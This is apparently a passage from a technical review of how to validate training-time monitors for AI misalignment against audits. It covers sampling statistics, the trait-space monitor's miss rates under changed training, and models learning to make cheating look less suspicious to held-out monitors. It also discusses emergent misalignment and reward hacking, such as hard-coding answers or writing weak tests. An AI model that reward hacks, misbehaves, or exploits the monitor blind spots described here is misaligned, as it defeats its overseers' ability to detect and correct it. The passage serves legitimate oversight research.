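### Why the saving vanishes for rare failures

For a pass-or-fail monitor, ρ² depends only on the sensitivity (Se), the specificity (Sp) and the prevalence (π). The monitor flags a share φ = πSe + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) of all items, and

ρ² = π(1 − π)(Se + Sp − 1)² / (φ(1 − φ)).

With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the savings are:

| Prevalence | Share of flags that are real | Audits saved |
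|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 61% |
| 1% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

When failures are uncommon and specificity is high, ρ² is close to the sensitivity multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. False alarms stay at about 2% of all items however rare failures become. At a prevalence of 0.1%, nearly all the variation in the number of flags comes from false alarms, so an unusually high flag count is only weak evidence that the sample contains more failures than expected.

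Improving the monitor's sensitivity doesn't help much. At 0.1% prevalence, a monitor that caught every failure would still save only 5% of audits if its specificity stayed at 98%. Raising specificity to 99.99% and leaving sensitivity at 90% would save 81%.

Chen and colleagues' skin-cancer example shows the same problem in real data. Melanoma appeared in 1.8% of the images. Detecting a one-point change in that rate took 1,334 expert labels without a classifier and 1,296 with the most helpful of three classifiers, a reduction of 3%. That classifier ranked a random melanoma above a random image without melanoma 83% of the time, so a team looking only at this common measure of accuracy might have expected a much larger reduction.

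### Sample-size formulas

Suppose a team wants to detect a difference of Δ between the true failure rate and some reference value. Without a monitor, it needs

n₀ = (zα + zβ)² × π(1 − π) / Δ²

audits. If it also runs the monitor on N unaudited items, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive is equivalent to

n = ½ × [n₀ − N + √((n₀ − N)² + 4N × n₀ × (1 − ρ²))].

When N is much larger than n₀, this is approximately n₀(1 − ρ²).

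At 1% prevalence, detecting a difference of half a percentage point with 80% power takes 3,109 audits. Adding the monitor in the table above reduces this to 2,657 audits with 3,000 unaudited items, 2,318 with 30,000, and 2,257 with an unlimited number. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that the gains levelled off once there were 10 to 20 times as many unlabelled items as labelled ones.

If the pool of unlabelled data is small, even an excellent predictor can reduce the number of labels by much less than its accuracy suggests. In one of their examples, on classifying pancreatic cells, the best predictor had a ρ² of 0.98, but with only 500 unlabelled cells it reduced the number of labels by 61%, from 785 to 306.

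Comparing two models on separate items works the same way, with each model's variance reduced by its own ρ². If both models answer the same prompts, the reduction depends on the correlation between the change in the audit's verdict from one model to the other and the corresponding change in the monitor's verdict. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) averages the square of this correlation over all pairs of systems to rank automatic measures of translation quality. A score of 0.4 means that a measure saves about 40% of human labels.

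A monitor can predict audit results well within each of two models without shrinking the audit needed to compare them. For example, a monitor that flags every question about weapons may correlate with the audit for both models, because both fail mostly on those questions. But it flags the same questions for both, so its flags give no information about which model is safer.

All these formulas assume independent items. If the items are checkpoints from a few runs, the number of runs still limits the study. Chen and colleagues leave the extension to clustered data for later work.

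### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner et al., 2024) proves a limit on these savings. A judge that is only as accurate as the model it evaluates can at best halve the number of reference labels needed, according to the summary in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026).

For a pass-or-fail monitor, the limit follows from the formula for ρ². The model's accuracy is one minus its failure rate, so a monitor that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many errors as there are failures. Suppose there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches c of them and raises F false alarms. Its errors are the 100 − c misses plus the F false alarms. If these add up to 100 or more, then F is at least c, so at most half of its flags are real. Since the saving is roughly sensitivity times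 the share of flags that are real, it can't be much more than 100% × ½. The exact maximum is

(1 − 2π) / (2(1 − π)),

which is always below one half.

This derivation requires three conditions:

- The team audits a random sample.
- Fewer than half of the items are failures.
- The monitor isn't so bad that reversing its verdicts would make it more accurate than the model.

The same maximum applies to a monitor that produces a score, provided the probability of failure is at most 50% at every score. Mani and colleagues note that Dorner and colleagues assume the best weight is known exactly, so real savings will be smaller.

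At 5% prevalence, the monitor with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity is wrong on 2.4% of items. This is below the failure rate, so the limit doesn't apply, and the saving is 61%. At 1% prevalence, the monitor is wrong on 2.1% of items, about twice the failure rate. The limit applies, and the actual saving of 27% is well below it. If 1 in 10,000 items is a failure, a monitor can save more than half of the audits only if it is wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 items.

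### Estimating the weight from few audits

A team has to estimate the best weight from the same small set of audits it uses to estimate the failure rate. Mani and colleagues show that the weighted method is guaranteed to improve on using the labels alone only in the limit of many labels, which corrects the original claim that it always does. With few labels, errors in the estimated weight can add more noise than the monitor removes.

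For normally distributed measurements, the monitor helps only if its correlation with the audit is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audited observations. Mani and colleagues recommend cross-fitting, which splits the observations in half, uses each half to choose the weight for the other, and averages the two estimates. This raises the threshold to 1/√(n/2 − 2). A team with 24 audited runs would need a correlation above 0.21 without cross-fitting, or 0.32 with it. Many monitors of run-level failure rates should have a correlation that high.

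When failures are rarer, it takes far more audits before the monitor starts to help. By the paper's exact formula, the monitor with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity starts to help after about 280 audits at 1% prevalence and about 2,300 at 0.1%. Either sample would contain only two or three failures on average, so few teams would rely on a smaller one anyway. With 2,000 audits at 1% prevalence, having to estimate the weight reduces the saving from 27% to about 24%.

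Confidence intervals are a more serious problem. If a team uses all its audits both to choose the weight and to calculate the interval, the interval is always narrower than the ordinary one, even when the monitor is useless, so a narrower interval is not evidence that the monitor helped. Mani and colleagues tested this on protein data where the correlation between predictions and true labels was 0.81. With 20 labels, intervals calculated this way contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than the ordinary or cross-fitted intervals.

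In the extreme case where an audit finds no failures, the estimated covariance is zero, so the estimated weight is zero, and the method returns a failure rate of 0% with a zero-width interval. A team should instead use the exact bound, as it would without a monitor. If the team has audits from earlier runs, it can also use them to set the weight in advance, since the estimate is unbiased for any weight that doesn't depend on the new audits.

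### Correcting for known error rates

Another approach is to estimate the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate from the audited sample and use them to correct its flag rate:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate).

For the invented monitor, this is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn this into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, α. If F is the false-alarm rate, a model exactly at the limit would have a flag rate of α′ = F + (Se − F)α. The model passes if its observed flag rate is below

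α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/N + α²Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/n₂),

where N is the number of monitored items, n₁ the number of audited failures and n₂ the number of audited safe items. The last two terms under the square root allow for uncertainty about the monitor's error rates.

Suppose the limit is 2%, the true failure rate is 1%, and the team has 100,000 monitored items and 1,000 audited ones. The audited sample should contain about 10 failures. If the monitor has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the model passes only if its flag rate is below 2.97%. Its expected flag rate is 2.88%, so it would pass a little under 60% of the time. If the team ignored the monitor and tested the 1,000 audited items directly, the model would pass about 80% of the time.

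The monitor makes things worse because the test uses the audits only to calibrate it. The number of failures that the audits found, which is direct evidence about the failure rate, plays no other part. Feng and colleagues give the condition under which their test has more power than auditing alone:

(Se − F)² > [α²Se(1 − Se)/π + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/(1 − π)] / (π(1 − π)).

In this example, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 2.28, so the monitor does not help. Specificity would have to be about 99.6% for it to help. With a true failure rate of 10% and a limit of 15%, the right side falls to 0.40, so the same monitor helps.

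In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe model responses, Feng and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They argue for the test because it shows a team why a judge is inadequate. It would also outperform every practical method if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Those rates can change with the mix of cases, so rates from earlier runs may not apply.

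The paper claims to limit the risk of passing an unsafe model even with small samples, but its theorem allows that risk to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks only with the square root of the number of audited failures. With ten failures, the excess could be large, and the paper lists rare failures as a limitation.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, so the number of audited failures does matter. With enough data, this approach is as precise as weighted prediction-powered inference. To do better with few labels, the paper restricts each of the judge's error rates to a range calculated from the labelled data, normally a 75% interval. This reduces the estimate's variance but adds some bias. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the estimate's mean squared error,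 which combines bias and variance, was up to about 9% lower than that of the alternatives.

When failures are rare, the bias comes mostly from errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-alarm rate, so it flags 2.88% of items. If the team assumes a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, the simple correction gives a failure rate of 1.56%. If it instead gets the false-alarm rate right but assumes a sensitivity of 80%, the correction gives 1.13%. The half-point error in the false-alarm rate causes about four times as much bias as the 10-point error in sensitivity.

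Monitoring more items doesn't reduce this kind of bias. A team also needs a reliable upper limit on the failure rate to show that a model is safe enough, and a lower average error doesn't guarantee one.

### Choosing which items to audit

Every method so far audits a random sample, so most audits go to items that are almost certainly safe. A team can reduce the number of audits much further by auditing flagged items at a higher rate and then correcting for the uneven sampling. The simplest version is stratified sampling, in which the team audits separate random samples of flagged and unflagged items, then averages the two failure rates, weighted by group size.

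If a group makes up a share W of all items and has a failure rate p, the best plan is to give it audits in proportion to W√(p(1 − p)). Compared with the same number of random audits, the variance is then multiplied by

(√(Se(1 − Sp)) + √((1 − Se)Sp))².

For 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, this is 0.2, so the team saves 80% of its audits. Prevalence doesn't appear in the formula, so the saving is the same at 1% and 0.01%. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply, because the audited items are no longer a random sample of the whole. If the team audited the two groups in proportion to their size, it would save only 27% at 1% prevalence, as with prediction-powered inference.

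At 1% prevalence, a standard error of 0.25 percentage points takes 1,584 random audits or 317 well-chosen ones. Of the 317, about 95 go to flagged items and find about 30 failures. The other 222 go to unflagged items, where only about 1 in 1,000 is a failure. But about 80% of the time, those 222 audits will find no failures, and the team will estimate a failure rate of about 0.9%, which leaves out the failures that the monitor missed. If they find one missed failure, it will add 0.44 percentage points to the estimate.

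The 80% saving therefore holds on average over many studies, but a single study provides little evidence about missed failures. After 222 clean audits of unflagged items, the one-sided 95% upper bound on their failure rate is 1.3%, which is higher than the true rate for all items. Lowering that bound to 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean audits, however good the monitor is.

Skipping the unflagged items would remove 70% of the audits, most of which find nothing, but the estimate would then omit every case the monitor misses. The estimate would be 0.9% with the monitor above and 0.5% if the monitor's true sensitivity were only 50%, and the data would not show how many cases the monitor had missed. Medical researchers call this verification bias, and reweighting cannot correct it when some items have no chance of being audited.

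Active testing extends the same idea to individual items. After each audit, it re-estimates which remaining items would be most informative, chooses the next one at random with higher probabilities for those items, and weights the result to correct for the unequal probabilities. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines this with prediction-powered inference. Its method favours items whose predicted result is likely to be furthest from the true one, and mixes in a small amount of uniform sampling so that every item can be selected.

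They tested the method on four tables of numerical data and two image collections, with up to 500 labels per trial and 1,000 trials per dataset. It estimated a model's average error more accurately than random sampling in almost every comparison. Its 90% confidence intervals were narrower than those of the alternatives and needed no more labels to reach their stated coverage. Ordinary active testing did worse than random sampling on both image collections, probably because the model that chose the items predicted poorly where the errors were. A team whose monitor points to the wrong items could likewise get a less precise estimate than random sampling would give.

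Those experiments didn't include language models, but Shen and colleagues tested a stratified version of their method on responses from a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge. They sorted the responses into equal groups by the judge's confidence and had people label more responses from the groups with the most uncertain verdicts. With few labels, the mean squared error was more than 30% lower than with the best alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a team could reach the same accuracy with about 30% fewer labels. On toxic comments, the error was up to about 23% lower.

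## Experiments that compare training-time monitors with audits

How much auditing a monitor can save depends on its sensitivity and specificity, and few studies have measured either during training. The most detailed is the trait-space study by Nghiem and colleagues, which compared a monitor with an audit at 468 checkpoints. The monitor did very well on new datasets but often did badly when the team changed anything else in training.

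### How the trait-space monitor works

The monitor is meant to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws, and the models began giving harmful answers to questions that didn't involve code.

Nghiem and colleagues track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they write five instructions that tell the model to show it and five that tell the model to do the opposite, then pair every instruction with the same 30 questions. This gives 150 inputs on each side. They read the original model's activations at the last token of each input, in one chosen layer. The direction for trait t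 is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one:

dₜ = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

At checkpoint k, they average the activations over 115 fixed prompts to get hₖ. The model's movement along trait t since the start of training is

Δₜ = (hₖ − h₀) · dₜ

where h₀ is the same average for the original model. The seven movements make up the drift vector. Activations are about 80 times larger in some models than in others, so the researchers also divide by the length of h₀.

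A regressor, a formula fitted to data, then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each of the study's four models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, has its own regressor. The researchers fitted the regressors to 624 audited checkpoints from 48 runs on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests, and school maths problems.

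GPT-4o scores each answer in the 72-question audit from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A coherent answer that scores below 30 for alignment counts as misaligned. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate is above the audit's threshold of 6%.

The researchers chose a 6% threshold partly because the monitor worked well there. On the calibration data, a 5% threshold scored slightly better on their main measure but had a miss rate of 16.0%, compared with 8.4% at 6%. Because the audit uses the same threshold, moving it also changes which failures the monitor has to find. They also give a reason that doesn't depend on the monitor's performance, which is that 6% lies between the original models' background rate and the level at which misalignment becomes noticeable.

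### Results on new datasets

The test used three datasets that the regressors had not been trained on: risky financial advice; subtle misinformation about medicine, law and security; and number sequences with sinister associations. Using four models and three random seeds per dataset gave 36 runs of 13 checkpoints each. The audit labelled 217 checkpoints dangerous and 251 safe.

The monitor missed 4 of the 217, or 1.8%, and raised 5 false alarms, or 2.0%. A bootstrap that resampled whole runs gave 95% intervals of 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms. The alternatives did worse:

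| Monitor | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits, random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits, gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Seven traits, linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Persona vector, linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits affects the miss rate. The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, instead of the original traits, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

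The choice of regressor also matters, but the calibration data gave little help in making it. In cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a regressor to some of the data and tests it on the rest, the average of sensitivity and specificity was between 70.5% and 71.7% for all three types. Gradient boosting ranked the calibration checkpoints better than the random forest did, so a team could easily have picked it. On the new datasets, however, gradient boosting raised 29 false alarms and the random forest raised 5.

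Picking a subset of traits had the same problem. A monitor that used only harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case result on the calibration data, but it missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. Another that used only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility made the same decisions as the full version. The 1.8% miss rate therefore applies to one particular version of the monitor, and a team that builds its own version has to test it separately.

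The persona vector in the table comes from 2025 work by Runjin Chen and colleagues on monitoring and controlling a model's character traits. Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the vector for "evil" by generating 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful responses and taking the difference between their average activations. They measured how far each checkpoint had moved in that direction. The linear version missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and raised 64 false alarms. A random forest reduced the false alarms to 21 but missed 32 dangerous checkpoints.

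The persona vector still ranked checkpoints well. A random dangerous checkpoint scored higher than a random safe one about 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the seven traits. A team could reasonably use it to decide which checkpoints to audit first, but no version tested had both few misses and few false alarms.

A monitor's predictions can also correlate strongly with audit results while the monitor misses dangerous checkpoints. The researchers ran a second behavioural test, with 140 different prompts and a different grader, and compared it with the seven-trait monitor. The two agreed on 96.4% of checkpoints. On Qwen, the monitor's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the drop in the safety score, yet it missed 21% of the checkpoints that the second test marked as dangerous.

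To check GPT-4o's grading, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same answers from the last checkpoint of each run. The two graders disagreed on some individual answers (kappa was 0.69) but agreed on the overall label for each of the 36 runs. This agreement supports GPT-4o's grading, but it is weaker evidence that labels near the 6% threshold are reliable, because most runs were probably far from the threshold by the end.

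### When the alarms came

In 16 of the 24 dangerous runs, the monitor first raised an alarm at the checkpoint where the audit first found danger. It was early in four runs and late in four. On average, it was 0.4 training steps early, so it detects misalignment, but rarely before the audit does.

The timing also shows that all nine errors occurred near the point where a run became dangerous. Each of the four late alarms means that the monitor missed at least one dangerous checkpoint, and it missed only four in total, so every miss was the first dangerous checkpoint of its run. The monitor flagged each of these runs ten steps later. All five false alarms came shortly before a run became dangerous. The true failure rate was probably close to 6% in all nine cases. A 72-answer audit often gives the wrong label near that rate, so some of the errors may be the audit's.

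### Counting runs instead of checkpoints

A team may care less about individual checkpoints than about whether the monitor would catch a dangerous run at all. Nghiem and colleagues give no interval for the share of such runs it catches. The monitor flagged all 24 dangerous runs at some point, so the lower bound on that share is 88%, as calculated earlier.

This treats the 24 runs as independent, and the errors suggest that they weren't. Three of the four misses came from Gemma trained on subtle misinformation, one from each seed. Three of the five false alarms came from Llama trained on risky financial advice, again one from each seed. Since a new seed tended to repeat the same error, it is safer to count each pairing of a model and a dataset once:

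| What counts as one observation | Dangerous cases, all flagged | Sensitivity is above | Harmless cases, none flagged | False-alarm rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A run | 24 | 88% | 12 | 22% |
| A model and dataset | 8 | 69% | 4 | 53% |
| A dataset | 2 | 22% | 1 | 95% |

The bounds in the table are calculated from the study's counts and don't appear in the paper. True performance is probably better than these bounds, but the bottom row is the relevant one for a team that wants to use the monitor on new kinds of data.

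The 12 harmless runs were also easy cases because they all used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. The researchers ran a harder test with stories about extreme sports, training each model once on reckless stories and once on safety-conscious stories written for the same prompts. The safe stories changed Llama's activations along the seven traits 72% as much as the reckless ones did. The monitor flagged none of these 12 safe runs at their last checkpoint. Together with the 12 earlier runs, this puts the false-alarm rate at the end of a run below 12%.

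In the same test, the monitor's sensitivity was weak for Qwen. It missed 6 of the 96 dangerous checkpoints overall, including four of the eight from Qwen.

### What happened when the training changed

The main test changed the dataset and kept the rest of the training the same. Further tests with the random forest changed other things:

| Change | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets only | 4 of 217 (1.8%) | 2.0% |
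| Full fine-tuning | 83 of 382 (21.7%) | 0% |
| New 14-billion-parameter model, Phi-4 | 0 of 49 | 7.4% |
| New 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 | 55 of 55 (100%) | 0% |
| Few dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data | 68% of 316 | 0% |
| Models already misaligned at the start | 100% | 0% |

The original runs used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights fixed, while full fine-tuning changes all the weights. The drift built up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within ten under full fine-tuning, where the regressors predicted failure rates that were too low. Gradient boosting had a miss rate of 21.5%, almost the same as the random forest's. The random forest still ranked checkpoints well, and lowering its threshold to 3.5% would have cut the misses to 8.9%. But the researchers found that threshold using the test's own audit labels, which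 a team wouldn't have in advance.

A team could not have predicted from the original results that the monitor would work on Phi-4 and fail on the larger Qwen. It worked on one of these two new models, so the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of new models on which it works runs from 1% to 99%.

To test the monitor with few dangerous calibration checkpoints, the researchers calibrated it without any of the harmful-advice datasets, then ran it on them. The monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the calibration data included the extreme sports stories. Without those stories it missed 68%, because Llama had only three calibration checkpoints above 6% and Qwen and Gemma had none.

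For Qwen and Gemma, that result was certain in advance. A random forest predicts an average of the failure rates in its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate higher than the highest of them. If none of those rates is above 6%, the monitor can never raise an alarm. A team can check for this by counting the dangerous checkpoints in its calibration data, without running a validation study.

The monitor probably failed on models that were already misaligned because the drift vector measures movement from the start of training, and these models can stay misaligned without moving. Recalibration didn't produce a good monitor either. With the threshold at 20%, for example, the recalibrated monitor missed 19% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 38% of the others.

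The researchers had more success with longer training. Over 626 steps, harmless training also caused a lot of drift, and a monitor based only on movement along the main axis of drift flagged about 69% of harmless checkpoints. They fixed this by adding the number of training steps to the formula and a long harmless run to the calibration data. The new version missed no dangerous checkpoints and had false alarms on only one of the four models, at a rate of 2.8%. But the results were sensitive to the alarm threshold, which was set at a 50% estimated probability of danger. At 60%, the monitor would have missed 26% of Llama's dangerous checkpoints, and at 40% it would have flagged 25% of Qwen's harmless ones.

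After GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 instructions that define the traits, the miss rate on the original test rose from 1.8% to 8.8%.

### Why more checkpoints would not have helped

Auditing ten times as many checkpoints under the original conditions would not have revealed the 21.7% miss rate under full fine-tuning, because none of those checkpoints would have come from full fine-tuning. If the original miss rate had held across the resulting 2,170 dangerous checkpoints, the 95% interval would have been about 1.4% to 2.5%, assuming the checkpoints were independent. That estimate would have been accurate for those four models, trained with LoRA on those datasets.

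The existing data did show that the monitor could fail on a dataset not used to fit it. When Nghiem and colleagues fitted the regressors to three of the calibration datasets and tested them on the fourth, the average of sensitivity and specificity was only 72%, compared with 98% on the new datasets. When they left the bad medical advice dataset out of the fitting, the monitor missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

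This also helps explain why the main test went so well. Both of the new datasets that caused misalignment consisted of bad advice, and the calibration data already included bad medical advice. The 1.8% miss rate is therefore evidence about datasets that resemble the calibration data. To find out how well the monitor works on unfamiliar data, a team has to leave whole categories of dataset out of the calibration data.

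A few audits under the new conditions would also have exposed the worst failures. On the larger Qwen model, the monitor flagged none of the 117 checkpoints, although 55 were dangerous. Five audits chosen at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding at least one dangerous checkpoint. Under full fine-tuning, 83 of the 169 unflagged checkpoints were dangerous, so five audits would have done about as well. So few audits would have been enough only because failures were so common.

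### The cost of recalibration

Nghiem and colleagues say the monitor may need recalibration after a change of model, training method or starting point. They propose using it to trigger audits, not replace them. But if the monitor never raises an alarm, it triggers no audits that could show it needs recalibration. A team using the monitor therefore also needs to audit some unflagged checkpoints, especially after a change in training.

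Recalibration also requires a lot of auditing. For each of the four main models, the researchers audited 156 calibration checkpoints, which took 11,232 answers. That is as much auditing as 12 complete runs would need without a monitor. If the monitor never raised an alarm, a team would have to do 12 more runs under the same conditions to save as much auditing as calibration used. The monitor flagged 47% of checkpoints in the main test, and at that rate the team would need about 23 runs. A team that often changes its models or methods may never reduce its total auditing.

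Recalibration doesn't always restore the original performance. On the larger Qwen model, it reduced the miss rate from 100% to 16.4% (9 of 55 dangerous checkpoints). That is still about nine times the miss rate in the main test, and the estimate comes from only nine runs.

Recalibration can restore a monitor's performance if training shifted all its scores equally, but not if training moved the scores of failures closer to those of safe cases. Suppose the scores follow bell curves, with failures averaging three standard deviations above safe cases. A threshold two standard deviations above the safe average catches 84% of failures. If a change in training lowers every score by 1.5 standard deviations, the old threshold catches only 31%, but a new one can catch 84% again. If the change lowers only the failures' scores, the old threshold also catches 31%, but any threshold low enough to catch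 84% would flag more safe cases than before. The miss rate is the same in both cases, so a team needs to compare the scores of fresh audited failures with those of fresh safe cases to tell which change occurred.

The miss rate under full fine-tuning was mostly due to the threshold, since the monitor still ranked a random dangerous checkpoint above a random safe one 93% of the time. On the larger Qwen model, the uncalibrated random forest did so only 83% of the time, so it had also lost some of its ability to rank checkpoints.

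### Monitors kept out of training

A developer may train a model to score well on one monitor and hold another back as an independent check. The developer hopes the model will not learn to fool the second monitor, because that monitor has no influence on training.

Preliminary experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model suggest that this can fail. The model learned to write code in a setting where it could cheat, and training penalised it whenever one monitor flagged its work as suspicious. Some monitors were language models that read the text, and others were probes, small classifiers that read activations. Training against one kind sometimes made the other kind worse at telling cheating from honest work. In some cases cheating only looked less suspicious, and a new threshold would have helped. In others, honest code also began to look suspicious. The results varied a lot between monitors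 and come from a single model and task, so they don't show how often this would happen elsewhere.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has a more encouraging result. The researchers trained a model to be more honest, using probes as the only training signal. A new probe trained afterwards could identify honesty about as well as a probe on the original model, so the relevant information was still in the activations. But training a new probe requires new labelled examples, and the result doesn't guarantee that an old probe will still work at its old threshold. A validation study done before this kind of training therefore has to be repeated afterwards.

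### When misalignment appears

To plan a validation study, researchers need a rough idea of how many runs will go wrong and when. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide useful data in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, although they tested no monitor. They fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. In the audit, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10. They counted a model as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one.

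Two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and three more with one seed. Overall, 28% of the combinations of model and seed showed misalignment. At that rate, a team would need about 210 runs to get the 59 misaligned runs needed to show a sensitivity above 95%, even if the monitor missed none of them. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, so the choice of dataset strongly affects how many runs a study needs.

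The models that were misaligned with only one seed may not have behaved very differently with the other. Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.06 points worse with one seed and 0.99 points worse with the other. Only the larger gap was significant, although a gap of 1.02 points was significant for Qwen3-235B.

Schreiber and Goldstein also audited checkpoints during training and found that misalignment usually appeared late. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because the exact 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is 29% to 96%. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping early never avoided it at that 90% threshold.

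They defined a safe checkpoint as the last one without a significant difference between the insecure and secure versions, but a small audit can easily miss a real difference. A test that treats the two versions' averages on 240 prompts as separate samples has 80% power only for gaps of at least a quarter of a standard deviation. Searching several checkpoints for the last non-significant result also favours checkpoints that passed by luck. A team that uses this method should re-audit the chosen checkpoint with new responses.

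The onset also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A team that used one run to decide when to start monitoring could start too late in the next.

A monitor's measured performance also depends on which audit it is compared with. In the insecure-code runs, Schreiber and Goldstein found 15 cases in which the alignment score or the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, got significantly worse. Both got worse in only five cases. In eight others, truthfulness fell without a significant change in alignment, so a monitor that matched the alignment audit perfectly would have missed the decline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) similarly reports that a single misalignment rate can be low even when particular behaviours have changed substantially. That study used one seed for each model and dataset, so its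 uncertainty estimates leave out most of the variation between runs.

An internal signal can also match one change in behaviour by coincidence. Earlier research had linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the direction of the LoRA weights during training. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this link by training a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful financial advice, then safe advice, then harmful advice again. The weights turned sharply only in the first phase, even though the safe advice had changed the model's behaviour back.

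Hundreds of checkpoints from the first phase would have made the turn look like a reliable sign of misalignment, but they contained only one change from good behaviour to bad. The sample size for testing a monitor meant to detect such changes is the number of separate changes.

Rao and colleagues also found that the model seemed to recover from misalignment after only 40 safe examples. Most of this effect disappeared when they made the safe answers about as long as the harmful ones. A monitor could also learn to detect a difference in length, so a validation study should compare datasets that match in length and other superficial features.

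### Reinforcement learning

All of the trait-space results come from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, training strengthens the model's own answers that earn a reward. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing the task. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their seven directions would reveal misalignment that arises from reward hacking.

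Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, found that activations often revealed reward hacking while a model was still writing its answer, even when the text looked harmless. They recommend using such a monitor alongside checks of the finished answers. The monitor works on single answers, so a team would still have to show that it can track changes over a training run.

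*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a set of runs in which it is known when the hacking began. In these runs, a grader rewards the model according to a scoring guide. The researchers used the runs to test an automated detector that reads training logs and compares early checkpoints with late ones. The comparison matters because a single answer can look perfectly good when the shortcut is a gradual change in style. Each run has only one starting point, so it counts as one observation. The tests covered runs in which the grader had a single bias, and the researchers left combinations of biases for later.

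Coding tasks are well suited to larger studies because hidden tests can show whether a program really works. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, with two small models and 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, training problems and settings such as the learning rate. In one group of runs, the model could cheat by writing its own weak tests, and in another by hard-coding the answers to visible examples. They recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's answers were hacks.

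They then built a simulator that predicts this step before training begins. The simulator is not a training-time monitor, but the researchers also measured how much repeated runs vary. For each of eight recipes, they trained ten runs with different seeds and used five to predict the median onset in the other five. These predictions were off by 23.5% on average, compared with 11.3% for the simulator, which was fitted to ten runs of a smaller model.

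The onset of hacking varies even between real runs of the same recipe, so a team that checks a monitor's predicted onset against one or two runs could reject a good monitor or accept a bad one. The simulator's predicted onsets had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, but this estimate is also uncertain. It comes from only eight recipes, and its 95% interval is roughly 0.37 to 0.97.

The 325 runs took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or 28 hours each. At that rate, 59 runs that end in hacking would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, so run-level validation is feasible on small models. A claim about new recipes would need more variety than the dataset has. Even if all 33 recipes led to hacking and a monitor caught every one, counting each recipe once would show only that sensitivity is above 91%.

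## Experiments that estimate rare failures with fewer samples

Collecting 59 runs that end in reward hacking is feasible on small models because hacking is common there. But failures that happen once in 10,000 responses are too rare for ordinary audits to find in useful numbers. Statisticians in finance and manufacturing have long estimated small probabilities by changing how they sample, and researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models.

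### Sampling where failures are common

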